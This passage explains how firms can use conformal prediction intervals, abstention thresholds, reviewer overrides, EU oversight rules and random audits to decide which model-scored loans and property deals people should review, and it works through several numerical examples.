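A firm can also refer deals whose predicted range of outcomes is wide. Conformal prediction is a way of building such ranges around the forecasts of any model. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, applied it to 26,362 sales of apartments in Oslo. The basic version has four steps:

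1. Train a model on one part of the past sales.
2. Use it to forecast the prices in a second part, the calibration set, and record the size of each miss.
3. Find the miss that is larger than about 90% of the others.
4. Add that amount to each new forecast and subtract it to get the ends of the interval.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 sales and the 90th smallest miss is $40,000. If the model forecasts $500,000 for a new apartment, the interval runs from $460,000 to $540,000. If the new sale comes from the same mix as the old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 misses. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, in which case the interval contains the price. The 90% chance holds for any model and any distribution of errors.

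But the 90% is an average over all sales. If 95% of deals are common and their intervals contain the outcome 92% of the time, the intervals for the rare 5% could do so only 52% of the time:

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

Overall coverage would look perfect even though nearly half of the rare deals fell outside their intervals. Hjort and colleagues ran simulations with Oslo apartments and artificial prices, and every method they tried had about the right coverage overall, but coverage within small areas varied much more. No method can guarantee exact coverage for every combination of features without making the intervals infinitely wide.

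The basic version also gives every apartment an interval of the same width, so a firm can't use the widths to choose which ones to review. Dividing each forecast error by the forecast price makes the intervals wider for expensive homes. Giving nearby sales more weight in the calibration adapts the intervals to each neighbourhood, and in Oslo this made coverage more even across the city. But Hjort and colleagues split the sales at random instead of by date, so their test doesn't show how well the intervals would work in a changing market like the one that hurt Zillow.

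If a firm looks only at its most promising deals, the model's 90% intervals may contain the actual outcome less than 90% of the time. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) examined homes with high forecast prices in a dataset of 4,251 sales and found that ordinary intervals missed the actual price far more often than they should have. The paper's adjusted intervals were reliable for these homes.

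### Coverage of rare groups

Calibrating each group separately is the obvious remedy, but it requires enough past deals in every group. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration deals, and a 99% interval needs 99. With fewer, the interval has to be infinitely wide. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of forecasts for Alzheimer's disease, notes that setting the width to the largest recorded miss instead gives a coverage of n/(n + 1) for n deals, or 83% for five. The study also traces poor coverage to groups whose errors have heavier tails than the population's, which a single interval width doesn't allow for.

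For yes-or-no outcomes, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of an interval. A loan's set might contain "repay", "default", both or neither, and the lender can refer every loan whose set doesn't contain exactly one answer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested this on 15 datasets, including credit card defaults, fraud and truck failures, with a target coverage of 90%.

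| Cases | Rare outcomes covered, one threshold for all | Rare outcomes covered, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 datasets | 30.5% | 92.2% |
| Credit card defaults (22% of clients) | 57.7% | 90.3% |
| Truck failures (1.7% of records) | 0.8% | 89.8% |

The truck figure for a single threshold comes from gradient-boosted models. That threshold met its overall coverage target almost entirely by covering the common outcome. Separate thresholds for each outcome fixed this, but a prediction set that contains both answers counts as covering the rare one without helping the lender decide. On average, 38.3% of cases had a set with both answers or neither. At that rate, a lender with 10,000 applications would have to review 3,830.

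Singh and colleagues also derive the most that can be spent on each review before referral loses money, which is the reduction in the average cost of mistakes divided by the share of cases referred. If referral cut the cost of mistakes from $100 to $40 per application and the lender referred 38.3% of applications, each review could cost up to about $157. The basic formula assumes reviewers are always right. The limit is also an average, so a lender could do better by applying the referral rule to each loan and skipping reviews of the small ones.

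Some methods compromise between one threshold and many. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) found that existing methods either leave out rare classes too often or produce very large sets, and they use intermediate thresholds instead. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) aims for a chosen average coverage, with every class counted equally. That average can still hide poor coverage of one class, since nine classes at 95% and one at 45% average 90%.

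Even a 90% interval with exactly the right coverage leaves out one outcome in ten, and it doesn't limit how extreme that outcome can be. For a startup, the interval might run from zero to five times the money invested, whether the best outcomes return six times the money or 600.

### Ways of sharing the work

Many firms have a model screen deals, and people then choose among the ones it ranks highest. An investor might use a model to narrow 5,000 startups to 200, then pick ten of those. This saves the most time, but people never see the deals that the model ranked low. An unfamiliar startup with a score near the base rate would rarely make the list. The investor could reserve 20 of the 200 places for startups that a novelty detector flags, but would then have to drop 20 with higher scores.

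People can also collect facts and leave the forecast to the model. After a call, a loan officer might record whether a borrower in a lawsuit is the plaintiff or the defendant, and the model would give that fact the same weight every time. This should suit lenders whose officers find useful facts but overreact to them. It works only for facts that recur, because a model can't estimate the effect of something that has happened only twice. So an officer who discovers something rare, such as a forged bank statement, needs a way to stop the loan whatever its score.

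A third option is to let reviewers override the score only if they record a reason. The extra effort may discourage the small, unfounded changes that made demand forecasts worse. The firm should keep the original score, the new score, the reason and the eventual outcome, and use them to calculate the slope b from the previous section separately for each reason. If b is 0.9 for adjustments based on a cancelled budget and 0.1 for those based on a good relationship, the firm can apply the first almost in full and nearly ignore the second. Each estimate needs many overrides, so a short list of standard reasons works better than free text. But if recording a reason takes too long, reviewers may stop reporting useful doubts.

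Sometimes neither the model nor the reviewer can forecast how a deal will turn out, and the firm can only limit how much it could lose. A bank making its first loan to a satellite operator might lend $200,000 instead of $2 million and lend more if the company repays. The smaller loan adds only a hundredth as much to the variance of total profit. The bank gives up most of the interest it could have earned, so a limit makes sense mainly when a loss on the full amount would be hard to absorb.

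*When Alpha Breaks* (2026) applies limits of this kind to a model that ranks shares. It reduces investment only in the shares with the most uncertain forecasts, and it uses a separate check to decide whether to use the model at all on a given date. The check was necessary because uncertainty about individual shares didn't reliably show when the whole model had stopped working. Similarly, a limit on each loan won't protect a bank from a recession that affects thousands of ordinary borrowers, so the bank also needs a limit on its total lending.

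EU law restricts these choices for loans to individuals. The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, and requires human oversight of them, according to Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance*. The overseers must have the necessary competence, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amendment postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that systems already in use by then generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the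 person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. These rules protect individuals, so they don't cover most deals between businesses, though they may cover a loan to a sole trader.

### Learning what the rules miss

If a firm reviews only the deals that its rules select, it can't find out what the rules overlook. Random audits can help. Suppose the rules leave 10,000 deals a year to the model, and a reviewer also judges a random 300 of them. Once the outcomes are known, the firm finds six deals where the reviewer was right and the model was wrong. That suggests about 200 such deals among the 10,000, with a 95% range from roughly 70 to 430. The firm should also count the deals where the model was right and the reviewer was wrong, since reviewing all the deals would have added such mistakes.

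Audits are less informative about very rare mistakes. If an audit of 300 deals found none, there could still be up to about 100 in the year. The firm can learn more from the same effort by auditing half of its large deals and one in 50 of its small ones. To estimate totals, it would then count each audited large deal twice and each audited small deal 50 times.

The firm can test the referral rule by leaving a random share of the selected deals unreviewed. Comparing their results with those of the reviewed deals gives an estimate of e_M − e_R, which the firm would otherwise have to guess. Skipping reviews of $2 million deals could be expensive, so the firm might limit the test to deals slightly above the break-even size, where a skipped review costs little, though the result may not hold for the largest deals.

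Audits can't reveal the outcomes of deals the firm turned down. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows that when a firm observes only some outcomes, the data are compatible with a range of values for the average loss in the worst cases. It calculates how much observing each hidden outcome would narrow that range and ranks the outcomes by the reduction per unit of cost. A lender could use such a ranking to decide which kinds of refused applicants to accept as a test.

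Reject inference is cheaper. It assigns estimated outcomes to refused applicants and adds them to the training data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) compares several versions on synthetic data and describes a trade-off between reducing bias in the training data and keeping the model accurate. The estimates also depend on assumptions about the refused applicants that the lender can check only by lending to some of them.

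The firm can make that check by occasionally accepting low-scored deals, and it can limit its losses by keeping those deals small. In the earlier example, the bank lost about $240,000 to defaults by lending $10,000 to each of 200 applicants it would normally refuse. With $2,000 loans, the same default rate would cost $48,000, and the bank could estimate that rate just as precisely. But people may find it easier to repay $2,000 than $10,000, so the bank would have to make some of the test loans at full size before applying the result to larger loans.
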